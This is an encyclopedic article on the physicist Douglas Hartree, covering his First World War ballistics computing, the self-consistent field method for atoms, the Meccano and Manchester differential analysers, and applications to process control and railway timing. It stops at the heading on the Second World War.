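# Douglas Hartree: from Cambridge physicist to British computing pioneer

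## Hartree's education, career and way of calculating

Douglas Rayner Hartree (1897–1958) was an English mathematical physicist who spent his working life on differential equations that no formula can solve. A differential equation describes how a quantity changes from point to point or from moment to moment, and solving it means finding the quantity itself. For most real problems, such as the flight of a shell, the structure of an atom or the cooling of a steel ingot, this can be done only by arithmetic, often a great deal of it. Hartree at first did the arithmetic with pencil and paper. In the 1930s he brought an American calculating machine, the differential analyser, to Britain, and after 1945 he advised the builders of the first British electronic computers. Physicists and chemists know him mainly for the self-consistent field, a method of calculating the structure of atoms.

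In his obituary *Douglas Rayner Hartree* (1959), the physicist Charles Galton Darwin judged that quite a number of people were making equally important contributions to quantum theory, but that nobody else in the world had Hartree's gift for putting problems into a form that could be solved by arithmetic. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Douglas Rayner Hartree* (2008) leads with his work in numerical analysis, the study of numerical methods for solving problems, and treats the physics as its main application.

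Hartree worked in Cambridge and Manchester, apart from two wars and some visits abroad. The dates below mostly follow Darwin's obituary and Darwin and Agar's entry, *Hartree, Douglas Rayner* (2004), in the Oxford Dictionary of National Biography.

| Years | Place or post |
|---|---|
| 1910–15 | Bedales School, Hampshire |
| 1915–16 | St John's College, Cambridge, as a scholar in mathematics |
| 1916–18 | War service in A. V. Hill's anti-aircraft group |
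| 1919–22 | Cambridge again, to finish his degree |
| 1924–27 | Fellow of St John's College (PhD 1926) |
| 1928–29 | Fellow of Christ's College, Cambridge |
| 1929–37 | Professor of Applied Mathematics, Manchester (Fellow of the Royal Society 1932) |
| 1937–46 | Professor of Theoretical Physics, Manchester, mainly on leave for government work during the war |
| 1946–58 | Plummer Professor of Mathematical Physics, Cambridge, until his death on 12 February 1958 |

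Hartree probably finished his studies in 1922, though biographers disagree about the year he graduated. Darwin and MacTutor's *Douglas Rayner Hartree*, an online biography from the University of St Andrews, give 1921, while the Complete Dictionary gives 1922. He took a first in Part I of mathematics and a second in Part II of natural sciences. *Douglas R. Hartree (1897-1958)* (Durand-Richard, 2016) dates the mathematics examinations to 1921 and the physics examinations to 1922, which would account for both years. The Trumpington Local History Group (2023) lists him as a physics student in 1921, which is consistent with these dates.

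### The anti-aircraft group, 1916–18

On the night of 8 September 1915, a Zeppelin raid on London killed 20 people, and the attackers escaped unharmed. *Anti-aircraft guns all day long* (Barrow-Green, 2015) quotes a witness who watched the guns flash and thought the shots "all went very wide of the mark". Britain had no anti-aircraft guns before 1914. Early in 1916, the Ministry of Munitions set up an Anti-Aircraft Experimental Section under A. V. Hill, a physiologist with a Cambridge mathematics degree, who staffed it mostly with Cambridge mathematicians.

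Hartree joined the group after his first year as an undergraduate. Its members included Ralph Fowler, who later guided Hartree's research, and Hartree's father William, who had retired from teaching engineering at Cambridge in 1913. William was a skilled computer, a word that then meant a person who calculates. Some years after the war he began computing for his son, and he continued almost until his death in 1943. Darwin calls the relationship exceptional because the father worked as his son's junior.

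Anti-aircraft gunners needed more than the army's existing range tables, although according to Barrow-Green (2007), in *Planes and pacifism*, some people thought it enough to turn those tables through ninety degrees. A gunner firing on a flat path at a stationary target needed to know only where the shell would land. An aircraft moved in three dimensions, so a gunner firing at one might need any point on the shell's path. He also needed the time at which the shell would get there, because a direct hit was so unlikely that the shell carried a time fuze, set to burst it close to the target. On a flat path one could treat the air's density as constant, but a shell that climbed thousands of feet met less and less resistance as the air thinned.

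One chart from this work gives the settings a gunner needed to hit an aircraft 11,000 feet up at a horizontal range of 5,500 yards. The line of sight to the aircraft rose at about 34 degrees, but the barrel had to point at 40 degrees, with the fuze set to 13.9 on its scale.

Drawing such a chart required calculating the trajectories first, and the equations of motion have no exact solution when air resistance is included. Barrow-Green describes three ways around this. The first is to calculate each point of the path separately, which confines an undetected error to a single point but takes far too long when every point matters. Hill's group used the other two: interpolating between trajectories already calculated and integrating the equations in small steps.

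Numerical integration of this kind is simple in principle. In an illustrative example with round figures, a shell has a horizontal velocity of 450 metres per second and a vertical velocity of 600, so its speed along its path is 750. If the air at this speed and height slows it by 75 metres per second every second, the horizontal velocity falls by 45 a second and the vertical by 60, and gravity takes roughly another 10 a second off the vertical. After half a second the velocities are about 427.5 and 565. Multiplying the average velocities over the step by half a second gives a position about 219 metres along and 291 metres up. But the shell is now moving at about 709 metres per second in slightly thinner air, so the resistance is lower than at the start of the step. The person calculating reworks the step with an average resistance, repeats this until the figures stop changing, and goes on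 to the next half-second. A whole flight takes dozens of steps, and a range table takes many flights. Astronomers had long worked in this way. Hartree learned to do it with pencil and paper and with hand-cranked desk machines such as the Brunsviga.

His own contribution, at the age of 20, was to change the independent variable, the quantity that advances by a chosen amount at each step. Traditionally this was the angle between the shell's path and the horizontal, and computers worked out the position and time from it. Hartree used time instead and calculated everything else from that. Darwin thought the reform "must have been rather disturbing for the older practitioners", but by 1959 it was standard practice.

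The advantage is easiest to see in steep fire. In the example above, gravity bends the path by less than half a degree in the first second, while the shell climbs more than 500 metres. Near the top of the flight, the angle changes much faster. Equal steps in angle therefore cover very unequal distances along the path, and for a shell going straight up the angle is useless, since it stays at ninety degrees all the way to the top. Time advances evenly throughout the flight, and the fuze setting also depends on it.

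In 1920 Hartree published a short article on these calculations in *Nature*. According to Durand-Richard, it was largely about standardising the work so that it would run smoothly over a whole set of trajectories. It is less clear how much the mathematics helped to bring down aircraft. Hill wrote in the spring of 1918 that the anti-aircraft gun had "not done much up to date", although he believed the new charts had done a lot to educate the gunners.

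### Conditions at both ends

Calculating a shell's path step by step from the muzzle shows where the shell goes if the gun points in a given direction. But the gunner knows where the gun and target are and needs to find the direction. Mathematicians call this a two-point boundary problem, because there are conditions at both ends of the path and the calculation can start from only one of them. Darwin describes the old method, which was to calculate several complete trajectories, some passing above the target and some below, and then interpolate between them.

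The equation y'' = y, where y'' is the rate at which the slope of the curve y changes, shows how this works. The solution must satisfy y = 0 at x = 0 and y = 1 at x = 1. Integrating from x = 0 requires the slope there, which is not given. A guess of 1 leads to y = 1.1752 at x = 1, which is too high. In this example, the height of the curve is proportional to its starting slope, so the correct slope is 1 divided by 1.1752, or 0.8509.

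One correction is enough because the equation is linear, meaning that y and its rates of change appear only to the first power and never multiply one another. If a linear equation has an extra term, or y does not start from zero, finding the correction takes a second trial. If the equation is changed to y'' = y², with the same two conditions, this method no longer works. A starting slope of 1 now gives 1.0875 at the far end. Scaling it down as before gives a slope of 0.9196, but integrating again gives 0.9932, which is too low. Interpolating between the two trials suggests 0.9253, and a third integration reaches 1.0000 to four decimal places. Other nonlinear problems can take more than three passes. Air resistance makes the equations of a trajectory nonlinear too, and each pass meant calculating a full trajectory by hand. Hartree met the two-point problem again in his equations for atoms,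 and much of what he later wanted from machines was for them to take over the repeated trials.

### Mistakes and the size of the step

In step-by-step integration, each step starts from the results of the previous one, so an error in one step affects every step after it. Hill's group had some experience of errors in calculation. The statistician Karl Pearson and his staff at University College London did much of its routine computing, and in the autumn of 1917 one of Hill's mathematicians, H. W. Richmond, queried some figures that did not seem to match the data. Pearson took this as an insult to his staff and decided to resign. Hill needed all his tact to persuade him to stay. Much later, Hill attributed the error to Pearson.

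Hartree set out his view of mistakes in *Numerical Analysis*, a 1952 textbook that grew out of his lectures at Cambridge for people who wanted to use the university's electronic computer and needed to know how to prepare a problem for it. He wrote that no person or machine is infallible. The aim is "to find all mistakes that are made" rather than to avoid them altogether, and a calculation without adequate checks is unsatisfactory. He thought it almost worthless for the person who did a sum to repeat it as a check, because "it is much too easy to make the same mistake twice."

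Darwin, who admired the book as a piece of craftsmanship, picked out places where it contradicts school algebra. One is the formula for quadratic equations, which Hartree considered often nearly useless when the two roots are far apart. For example, the equation x² − 60x + 1 = 0 has a small root of 0.01667. Someone working to four figures takes the square root in the formula as 59.97, subtracts it from 60, halves the result and gets 0.015. The formula is correct, but this answer is ten per cent out, even without any slip in the arithmetic, because the subtraction loses nearly all the significant figures. The remedy is to calculate the large root, 59.98, and divide it into 1. Many algebra books also solve simultaneous linear equations by determinants, which Hartree said was never the best way. Written out in full, a determinant with ten rows contains more than three and a half million products.

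The choice of method matters even more in partial differential equations, where the unknown depends on more than one variable, as the temperature inside a cooling ingot depends on both position and time. A digital calculation has to divide both into steps, and larger steps mean less work. Darwin cites an equation that one could treat in two seemingly equivalent ways, depending on whether time or position came first. One way allowed steps 8,000 times as large as the other with no loss of accuracy. If the better arrangement took an hour, the worse one would take about eleven months of continuous running. Darwin does not say who found this, but he uses it to explain why deciding on the steps before using the machine was so large a part of the work, and why people brought their problems to Hartree.

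People constantly brought Hartree calculations to do. During the Second World War he carried other people's calculations with him on the train between Manchester and London. Darwin repeats a story that Hartree once apologised for how little he had finished, explaining that the train had been so full that he had to stand in the corridor, where passengers kept jogging his elbow.

During the rest of his career, Hartree worked with both analogue and digital machines. An analogue machine represents numbers by physical quantities, such as a length on a slide rule or the rotation of a shaft, and is only as accurate as its parts. A digital machine represents numbers by digits, as the Brunsviga did with its toothed wheels, and can be made more accurate by adding digits.

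In 1921, Hartree was still an undergraduate, and his only tools were the desk machine and the habits he had formed calculating the paths of shells. That year the Danish physicist Niels Bohr came to Cambridge to lecture on the quantum theory of the atom, and Hartree later considered the visit the most important event in his scientific career. Physicists then had to work with both classical and quantum theory, which each seemed right but seemed to contradict each other. In one of his earliest papers, Hartree tried to get closer to the light quantum by studying an electromagnetic wave that varied across its front, but like other such attempts of the time, this came to nothing. He did better calculating the properties of particular atoms, with Fowler as his mentor. Jurkowitz (2013), in *Douglas Hartree and Ralph Fowler’s World War I ballistics*, argues that both men carried their methods of computing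 over from trajectories to atoms. This seems plausible for Hartree at least, since for an electron in an atom he also had to integrate a differential equation step by step, with a condition to meet at each end.

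## The self-consistent field method for atoms

Erwin Schrödinger published his wave equation in 1926. Leaving relativity aside, physicists could write down an exact equation for any atom, but they could solve it exactly only for atoms or ions with a single electron, such as hydrogen. When there are two or more electrons, they repel one another, so the equation does not separate into parts that can be solved independently.

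Tabulating the full wave function is impractical, as Hartree illustrated in a 1948 report for the Physical Society, which Darwin quotes. An iron atom has 26 electrons and each needs three coordinates, so a single wave function depends on 78 variables. A table with only ten values of each variable would have 10⁷⁸ entries, and the solar system does not contain enough atoms to print it.

Hartree gave each electron its own wave function and let it move in the average electric field of the nucleus and the other electrons. Iron's wave functions then need only seven tables of one variable each. He worked this out in 1927, while still in Cambridge, and published it in January 1928. Some accounts wrongly place the invention in Manchester.

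### The equation for one electron

Hartree chose units that remove the physical constants from the equation. Lengths are in multiples of the Bohr radius, 0.0529 nanometres, and energies in a unit of 27.2 electronvolts that now bears his name. For one electron in an atom with nuclear charge Z, the Hartree equation is

−½∇²ψ − (Z/r)ψ + W(r)ψ = εψ

Here ψ is the electron's wave function, and |ψ|² gives the density of its charge at each point. The first term represents kinetic energy, and ∇² adds up the curvature of ψ in the three directions of space. The second is the attraction of the nucleus, at distance r. On the right, ε is the energy of the electron, which can take only certain values. W is the repulsion from the other electrons, with each one treated as a cloud of charge:

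W(r) = sum over the other electrons j of ∫ |ψⱼ(r′)|² / |r − r′| dr′

The integral adds up the repulsion from every small piece of cloud, each divided by its distance from the electron. The sum leaves out the electron's own cloud, because an electron does not repel itself.

Hartree then took W to be the same in all directions. This is the central field in the title of his paper, *The Wave Mechanics of an Atom with a Non-Coulomb Central Field* (1928), and it is "non-Coulomb" because the clouds partly shield the nucleus, so that the pull no longer follows the inverse-square law. In a central field the wave function splits into an angular part, which has a known formula, and a radial part P(r)/r. Only P remains to find:

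P″ = [2W(r) − 2Z/r + l(l + 1)/r² − 2ε] P

The whole number l determines the electron's angular momentum, and P² is the charge per unit of distance from the nucleus. Hartree integrated this equation by hand.

It is a two-point boundary problem, because P must be zero at the nucleus and fall to zero far from it. The unknown is the energy ε, which takes the place of the gunner's angle of fire. For hydrogen the right value is −0.5, and P rises to a peak of 0.37 at one Bohr radius and falls to 0.0005 at ten. If one starts at the nucleus with the same slope but sets ε to −0.51, an error of two per cent, P at ten Bohr radii comes out at 6.8, which is eighteen times the true peak.

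Rounding errors grow in the same way, and Hartree called an integration "unstable" when a small error led to larger ones further on. He therefore integrated outwards from the nucleus and inwards from a great distance, and adjusted ε until the two curves joined smoothly. He also derived equations for how a solution changes when ε or the field changes slightly, which saved him from repeating the whole integration at each trial.

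### The loop, and helium as an example

All this assumes that W is known, but W depends on the wave functions of the other electrons, which are just as unknown. Hartree dealt with this by successive approximation:

1. Guess the field.
2. Solve the radial equation in that field for each group of electrons, finding ε and P.
3. Add up the values of P² for all the electrons to get the charge at each distance.
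4. Calculate the field of that charge. The part inside a given radius acts as if it were at the centre, and each part outside contributes in inverse proportion to its own distance from the centre.
5. Compare the new field with the guess. If they disagree, improve the guess and return to step 2.

The second part of *The Wave Mechanics of an Atom with a Non-Coulomb Central Field* (1928) gives the name "self-consistent field" to a field that reproduces itself in this way.

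One can follow the loop on paper for a simplified helium atom, in which each electron's wave function must have the form e^(−kr). A larger k means a tighter cloud. The field then depends only on k, and solving the equation means finding the k that gives one electron the lowest energy in the field of the other. Suppose the first guess is k = 2, the value for an electron attracted by the full charge of the nucleus. In the field of that cloud, the best k for the other electron is 1.600. This looser cloud shields the nucleus less, so the next pass gives a tighter one, with k = 1.713. Further passes give 1.680, 1.690 and 1.687, and the values settle at 1.6875.

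Hartree noted that using each result as the next guess, as here, does not always converge, and he had a rule for choosing a better guess. In this example, each pass overshoots. Starting the second pass from 1.68, a fifth of the way back from 1.600 towards 2, gives 1.690 on that pass and saves two passes.

Hartree tabulated P, so he did not restrict it to a simple formula. For helium, the method gives ε = −0.918 for each electron. Each ε includes the full repulsion between the two electrons, 1.026, so adding the two values counts the repulsion twice. Subtracting it once gives the total energy of the atom, −1.836 − 1.026 = −2.862.

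| Wave function for helium | Total energy (atomic units) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple exponentials, k = 2 | −2.750 | 5.3% |
| Simple exponentials, k = 1.6875 | −2.848 | 1.9% |
| Self-consistent field | −2.862 | 1.4% |
| Exact | −2.904 | |

The figure Hartree published in 1928 looked better than this. He used ε to estimate the energy needed to remove one electron and got 24.85 volts, against an observed 24.6. But two errors partly cancel. Using ε makes the result too large because it treats the remaining electron's cloud as fixed, although the cloud tightens when the other electron leaves. The average field makes the result too small. Subtracting the total energy of the atom from that of the ion, which is exactly −2, leaves only the second error and gives 23.4 volts.

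The missing 0.042 units come from the electrons avoiding one another from moment to moment. When one of helium's electrons is to the left of the nucleus, the other is more likely to be on the right. In an average field it is equally likely to be on either side, so the two spend too much time close together and the calculated energy is too high. Thirumalai and Heyl (2014), in *Energy levels of light atoms in strong magnetic fields*, put the usual error from this source at 1 to 2 per cent of the total energy. For helium it is 1.1 electronvolts, about a quarter of the energy needed to break a hydrogen molecule in two.

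The Norwegian physicist Egil Hylleraas had a better method for helium. He included the distance between the two electrons in the wave function and came within 0.0016 electronvolts of the measured energy. But according to Park's *Between Accuracy and Manageability* (2009), the number of terms grew so fast with the number of electrons that even in the early 1960s nobody had reported success with any atom heavier than lithium, which has three. Hartree's first results already included the rubidium ion, which has 36 electrons. He had worked on the heavier atoms first, and tried helium because his values of ε for them agreed so well with X-ray measurements. He later worked on copper and mercury, sometimes with his father.

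### Gaunt and Slater on why it worked

The method gave good figures, but its relation to Schrödinger's equation for the whole atom remained unclear, since Hartree had not derived it from that equation. He had treated |ψ|² as a real cloud of charge, removed each electron's action on itself as a separate correction, and adjusted the field until the charge distribution calculated from it reproduced the same field. The American physicist John Slater (1930) wrote that to many people the method had seemed "to stand rather apart from the main current of quantum theory" and to contain "arbitrary and empirical elements".

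The Cambridge physicist J. A. Gaunt examined Hartree's method in *A Theory of Hartree's Atomic Fields* in 1928. *Majorana Solutions to the Two-Electron Problem* (Esposito and Naddeo, 2012) reports that he criticised the use of a simple product of one-electron wave functions in place of one complete wave function for the atom, but accepted that Hartree's functions were good approximations. Slater had calculated the charge density of helium by a different method before he saw Hartree's paper. His values differed from Hartree's by no more than one or two per cent at any point.

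Slater's 1930 note gave the more general answer by connecting the method with the variation principle. According to this principle, the average energy of any trial wave function is never below the true lowest energy, so the best trial function of a given kind is the one with the lowest average. Suppose the trial function is a product with one factor for each electron, and all but one of the factors are held fixed. The remaining factor must then satisfy Hartree's equation for its electron to give the lowest average energy. Running through the loop is therefore a search for the best product.

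The simplified helium atom shows this. The total energy of two electrons with the same k is k² − 3.375k, which is lowest at k = 1.6875, the same value the loop settled on. The German physicist Georg Kellner had found this value in 1927 by minimising the energy, without using a self-consistent field. So the method was much less arbitrary than it looked, and its remaining error came from the product form.

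### Fock's equations and exchange

A simple product has another fault, which helium in its lowest state does not reveal. It assigns electron 1 to one wave function and electron 2 to another, as if one could tell them apart. Electrons are indistinguishable, and their joint wave function must change sign when two of them swap places. For two electrons in states a and b, the combination

ψₐ(1)ψ_b(2) − ψ_b(1)ψₐ(2)

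does this. It is zero if a and b are the same state, which is Pauli's exclusion principle: no two electrons can share a state. Hartree had observed that rule in deciding how many electrons to put in each group, but his product did not contain it. For more electrons, the corresponding combination is a determinant.

In 1930 the Soviet physicist Vladimir Fock applied the variation principle to a wave function of this kind, as Slater suggested independently. The result is Hartree's equation with further terms on the left. The equation for electron i gains one such term for every other electron j of the same spin:

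− [∫ ψⱼ(r′)ψᵢ(r′) / |r − r′| dr′] ψⱼ(r)

In the ordinary repulsion term, ψⱼ appears twice inside the integral and ψᵢ stands outside. Here one ψⱼ has swapped places with ψᵢ, which is why the term is called exchange. Exchange lowers the energy because electrons of the same spin now keep apart. The two electrons in helium's lowest state have opposite spins, so there is no exchange between them and the calculated energy remains −2.862. The Hartree–Fock method therefore still leaves out the way these two electrons avoid each other.

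Hartree and his father William explained in *Self-Consistent Field, with Exchange, for Beryllium* (Hartree and Hartree, 1935) that exchange made the arithmetic much heavier. Beryllium has two electrons in an inner group (1s) and two in an outer group (2s). Without exchange, one can solve the equations for 1s and 2s separately in a given field and choose the overall size of each function afterwards. With exchange, each equation contains the other function, so their relative size matters from the start. The Hartrees had to guess a constant for this relative size, and they needed a second constant to make the two functions orthogonal, meaning that their product adds up to zero over all distances.

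For each pair of guesses they had to find ε as before. They then interpolated between several pairs to satisfy both conditions at once, recalculated the field and began again. Including exchange made each integration barely harder, but they needed many more of them. They stopped when the estimated and calculated charge functions agreed to within 0.001, and checked the work by solving the equations again with different constants.

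Including exchange improved the calculated energy of beryllium by a disappointingly small amount. Experiment shows that removing both outer electrons takes 2.024 times hydrogen's ionisation energy. The calculation gave 1.880 without exchange and 1.905 with it, which closed only about a sixth of the gap. When they began, the Hartrees had thought exchange was probably the most important effect that the original method left out, but this was not true of beryllium's energy, at least. Exchange did change the wave function considerably. The outer electron cloud contracted, and its mean square radius fell by about 12 per cent. This mattered because the older method consistently overestimated the diamagnetism of atoms, which depends on that radius.

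Father and son continued with heavier atoms and reached calcium by 1938. They hoped to reduce the work for argon and the potassium ion by interpolating the effect of exchange between the chloride and calcium ions. Interpolation looked promising for the inner electrons but was less straightforward for the outer ones.

The physicist Bertha Swirles worked on two other gaps in the theory. In *The relativistic self-consistent field* she replaced Schrödinger's equation with Paul Dirac's relativistic one. In a hydrogen-like atom the difference between the two depends on Z/137, which is about 0.03 for beryllium but 0.58 for mercury. In 1939 she and the two Hartrees published calculations for oxygen that combined several configurations, or ways of distributing the electrons among the groups. Oxygen normally has two electrons in 2s and four in 2p, but for some of its states one can mix in a second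 determinant with all six in 2p. The mixture can account for some of the electrons' avoidance of one another that a single determinant misses, but it requires solving more equations together.

Chemists now use the Hartree–Fock method mainly for molecules, often as the first stage of a more accurate calculation. *Many Electrons, One Determinant* (Loos, 2026), a chapter for doctoral students at the 2026 European Summer School of Quantum Chemistry, presents it as the most fundamental way of reducing the many-electron problem. Hartree tabulated P at successive distances, but programs now commonly build the wave functions from Gaussian functions, bell-shaped curves that make the integrals easier. They still repeat the calculation until the field is self-consistent, and many speed this up by combining the results of several earlier passes into the next guess. Further methods then estimate the energy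 that the average field leaves out.

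## The differential analysers at Manchester

Calculating the self-consistent field of one heavy atom with a desk calculator could take months, and most of that time went on integrating the same kind of equation repeatedly with slightly different numbers. In 1931 Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a machine that could do this integration. His differential analyser had six integrators, which the operators linked with shafts and gears to match the equation they wanted to solve. Hartree read about it and also heard of it from Slater, who was by then at MIT.

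### The integrator and the torque amplifier

An integrator is a horizontal disc with a small upright wheel resting on it. Suppose the wheel has radius a and touches the disc at a distance y from the centre. When the disc turns through a small angle dx, the surface under the wheel moves a distance y dx, so the wheel turns through an angle y dx / a. If y changes as the disc turns, the wheel's total rotation is

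(1/a) ∫ y dx

For example, a wheel of radius 2 centimetres, placed 4 centimetres from the centre, makes two turns for each turn of the disc. If the wheel starts at the centre and moves steadily out to 4 centimetres during one turn of the disc, its average distance is 2 centimetres and it makes one turn. On the other side of the centre, y is negative and the wheel runs backwards.

The wheel has to roll with the disc but also slide freely across it as y changes, so it can press only lightly and its shaft delivers very little force. In 1876 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, published the idea of solving differential equations with linked integrators. He first planned to pass a guess through two integrators, use the result as the next guess and repeat. He then saw that one pass would be enough if the machine forced its output to match its input throughout. He could not make this work because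 one integrator's wheel was too weak to drive the next and would slip under load.

Kelvin did build a machine for analysing tides. Each integrator worked alone, and people fed in the records by turning a crank to follow a curve. Robinson (2005), in *The Meccano Set Computers*, finds it curious that Kelvin never thought of having people follow the integrators' output in the same way, since their hands would have supplied the missing force.

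Bush, who did not know of Kelvin's proposal when he built his machine, used a torque amplifier that C. W. Nieman had invented a few years before. It works like a ship's capstan. A motor keeps two drums turning in opposite directions, with a band wrapped loosely round each. When the integrator's shaft turns, it tightens one of the bands. The drum then drags that band round, and the band turns the output shaft in the same direction as the integrator's shaft, with much greater torque. The gain is e^(μΘ), where μ is the coefficient of friction and Θ is the angle of wrap in radians. If μ is 0.25, three turns of the band multiply the torque by about 110. Two stages in series gave Bush a gain of around 10,000.

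### Solving y″ = −y with two integrators

The equation y″ = −y needs two integrators, A and B, whose discs turn together through the angle x. In A, the wheel's distance from the centre of the disc is −y, which equals y″ by the equation, so the wheel's rotation gives y′. A shaft carries this rotation to B, where it sets the wheel's distance, and the rotation of B's wheel gives y. A gear reverses the sign of y, and another shaft carries the result back to A to set the distance of its wheel. Gears also compensate for the factor 1/a.

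To start from y = 1 and y′ = 0, the operator sets A's wheel one unit from the centre on the negative side and B's wheel at the centre. At first B's wheel does not turn, so y stays close to 1. A's wheel turns backwards and makes y′ negative. This moves B's wheel off the centre, and y begins to fall.

| x | y | y′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | −0.479 |
| 1 | 0.540 | −0.841 |
| 1.571 | 0 | −1 |
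| 3.142 | −1 | 0 |
| 6.283 | 1 | 0 |

When y reaches zero, A's wheel is at the centre and y′ stops changing. B's wheel is then farthest from the centre and carries y past zero. A pen that moves along the paper with x and across it with y draws a cosine.

If the pen plots y′ against y instead, it should draw a circle, because y² + y′² remains 1. *The Differential Analyser Explained* (Irwin, 2009) reports that operators tested the machine's accuracy this way, since a slipping wheel or play in the gears turned the circle into a spiral.

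Other equations needed more parts. Differential gears, like those in a car's axle, added two rotations. Where an equation contained a function known only as a graph, the machine moved a cross-hair across the graph while an operator at an input table turned a crank to keep it on the curve. Hartree also kept a stock of partial set-ups for reuse, such as the loop above, which could supply a cosine to another part of the machine.

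Durand-Richard reports that setting up a new equation could take several days, but that each solution then took about 15 minutes. The analyser was therefore best for solving one equation many times with different constants, as in two-point boundary problems, which took about 15 runs on average.

### From Meccano to Metropolitan-Vickers

According to the Complete Dictionary, Hartree went to MIT in the summer of 1932 to see the machine and returned in 1933 to use it on the self-consistent field of mercury. Robinson, however, says he tried an atomic calculation there in 1932, while the IEEE Computer Society's *Douglas Hartree* and Ritchie (2018), in *Ventriloquised voices*, mention only a visit in 1933. Besides the speed, Hartree liked being able to watch the solution develop, because it showed how the quantities in an equation affected one another.

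Hartree thought photographs of Bush's machine looked "as if someone had been enjoying themselves with an extra large Meccano set". Meccano was a construction toy of metal strips, axles and gears that he had played with as a boy. He decided to build a model from Meccano to raise support for a full-size machine at Manchester, and recruited a physics student, Arthur Porter, to do most of the work.

Porter began with the torque amplifier, which he made in the laboratory workshop because Meccano parts seemed too light for it. He then built one integrator, an input table and an output table. These worked so well that Hartree had him add two more integrators, and later a fourth. The model of 1934 cost about £20 and was accurate to about 2 per cent, according to Robinson's *The Manchester Differential Analyzers*.

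Porter tested it on hydrogen, whose wave functions were already known, and went on to chromium for his master's degree. He used the logarithm of the distance from the nucleus, ρ = log r, as the independent variable, which spreads out the crowded region near the nucleus. With F = P/√r, the radial equation becomes

F″ = −G(ρ)F

This is the cosine equation with a varying multiplier G, which depends on the field, the electron's energy and its angular momentum. An operator fed in G from a graph. The machine had no unit for multiplying G by F, but a third integrator made one unnecessary, since

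∫ GF dρ = ∫ F d(∫ G dρ)

One integrator forms ∫ G dρ, and its output turns the disc of a second integrator, whose wheel sits at a distance F from the disc's centre. The rotation of the second wheel then gives ∫ FG dρ, the integral of the product. This works because the disc of a mechanical integrator can turn with any quantity in the problem, not only time or distance.

Porter called his chromium results approximate when he published them. Small errors grow quickly in an atomic wave function, so the model could give a good first guess for a calculation by hand but could not replace one.

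The model was much better than Hartree had expected, and it persuaded Sir Robert McDougall, the university's deputy treasurer, to give £6,000 for a full-size machine. Durand-Richard adds that Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) also contributed. Bush supplied plans and a list of possible improvements, and the Manchester firm Metropolitan-Vickers built the machine. It opened in March 1935 with four integrators and soon had eight, two more than Bush's machine. It was accurate to about one part in a thousand.

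### Why the atoms went back to pencil and paper

Hartree had wanted the machine for atomic calculations, but it was little used for them. Darwin explains that Fock had changed the problem by introducing exchange, and the new problem did not suit the analyser. Darwin dates this to after the machine was ready, but Fock had published in 1930. Hartree and his father did not begin to include exchange in their own calculations until around 1935.

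Exchange makes the equations harder to solve on the machine. Without it, the field is a known curve during each run, and an operator can feed it in from a graph. The exchange term contains an integral of the unknown wave function over all distances, including those the machine has not yet reached. The operator can guess the term, run the machine, redraw the graph and try again. Another option is to replace the integral with further differential equations, but these need more integrators and must satisfy their own conditions at the far end of the range. At a desk, the Hartrees could work to more figures and correct all their guesses together.

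Hartree obtained a grant from the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research to see what else the analyser could do. Metropolitan-Vickers brought problems about radio valves and the heating of insulators, and the Aeronautical Research Committee brought one about the flow of air close to a wing. Darwin thought this general service was more valuable than the atomic work would have been.

### Process control and time lag

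ICI's problem was how to control chemical plant automatically. A controller measures a quantity such as temperature, compares it with the desired value and adjusts the heating. A three-term controller adds three corrections: one proportional to the present error, one to the error accumulated over time (its integral), and one to the rate at which the error is changing. In a real plant the correction often arrives late, for example because the thermometer is some way downstream of the heater.

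A simplified case shows why this matters. Let θ be the error in temperature, and suppose the controller uses only the proportional term and acts on a measurement one minute old:

dθ/dt = −kθ(t − 1)

If k is 0.3 per minute, the error dies away smoothly. If k is 1, the temperature swings above and below the desired value, but each swing is much smaller than the last. If k is 2, the swings grow, nearly doubling with every full cycle. The stronger correction makes the control worse because it keeps pushing the temperature down after it has already fallen.

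A weak correction instead leaves a lasting error. If the plant begins to lose an extra degree per minute, the temperature settles 1/k degrees too low, which is 3.3 degrees when k is 0.3. The integral term keeps increasing the heating until this error is gone. The rate term acts against a rapid change before the error becomes large. The difficulty is choosing the strengths of all three terms for a given delay.

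To solve such equations, the analyser needed values it had produced earlier. Porter changed the input table of the Meccano model so that the pen and the cross-hair worked on the same curve, a fixed distance apart. The pen drew the result, and after the required delay that part of the curve passed under the cross-hair, where the operator fed it back into the machine. Hartree then had the full-size analyser altered in a similar way.

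He wrote up the work with Porter and A. Callender, but two of the Royal Society's referees advised against publishing it. *Referee's report by Charles Galton Darwin* (1935) found few faults in the methods but complained that the paper "does not fit in anywhere" and would suit an engineering journal better. *Referee's report by Sydney Chapman* (1935) judged the paper able but not important enough. *Referee's report by Geoffrey Ingram Taylor* (1935) recommended printing it in full, although it called the omission of one term a serious limitation. The Society published the paper in 1936.

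Darwin's obituary of Hartree, by contrast, overstates his influence. It says that a great deal of manufacturing might have been different without him, and calls him the first to study the three-term controller fully. *Development of the PID Controller* (Bennett, 1993) reports that Nicolas Minorsky had derived the same three terms in 1922 by analysing how a good helmsman steers a ship. American instrument makers reached them largely by experiment. One firm tried out the rate term on a cellulose plant in March 1935, and two were selling three-term controllers by 1939. Darwin is more reliable when he credits Hartree with seeing how to include a fixed time lag in the mathematics.

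### Railway running times

As a boy, Hartree had wanted to be a signalman, and he remained interested in railways. He was therefore well placed to help when railway staff asked him for the best running times for trains between Rugby and Euston in London.

The speed v of a train of mass m follows from the equation

m dv/dt = T(v) − R(v) − S(s)

where T is the pull of the engine, R the resistance and S the force needed to climb the slope at distance s along the line. Suppose a 400-tonne train is travelling at 25 metres per second, with a pull of 40 kilonewtons and a resistance of 20. On level track it gains 0.05 metres per second every second. On a slope of 1 in 200, climbing takes 19.6 kilonewtons and the train hardly gains any speed at all.

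No simple formula covers a whole train journey, because the engine's pull and the train's resistance come from measured curves and the slope changes from mile to mile. With a differential analyser, operators can feed in the forces and slopes directly from graphs, while one integrator turns acceleration into speed and another turns speed into distance. To repeat the run with another engine or a heavier train, they change a few curves or gears.

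Hartree also used a railway problem to explain the machine to the public. In 1947 he rebuilt part of the Meccano model in a glass case, set it up for an equation about the pull of a train, and took it to lectures around the country. Ritchie records that it was nicknamed the "Trainbox".

### The Second World War

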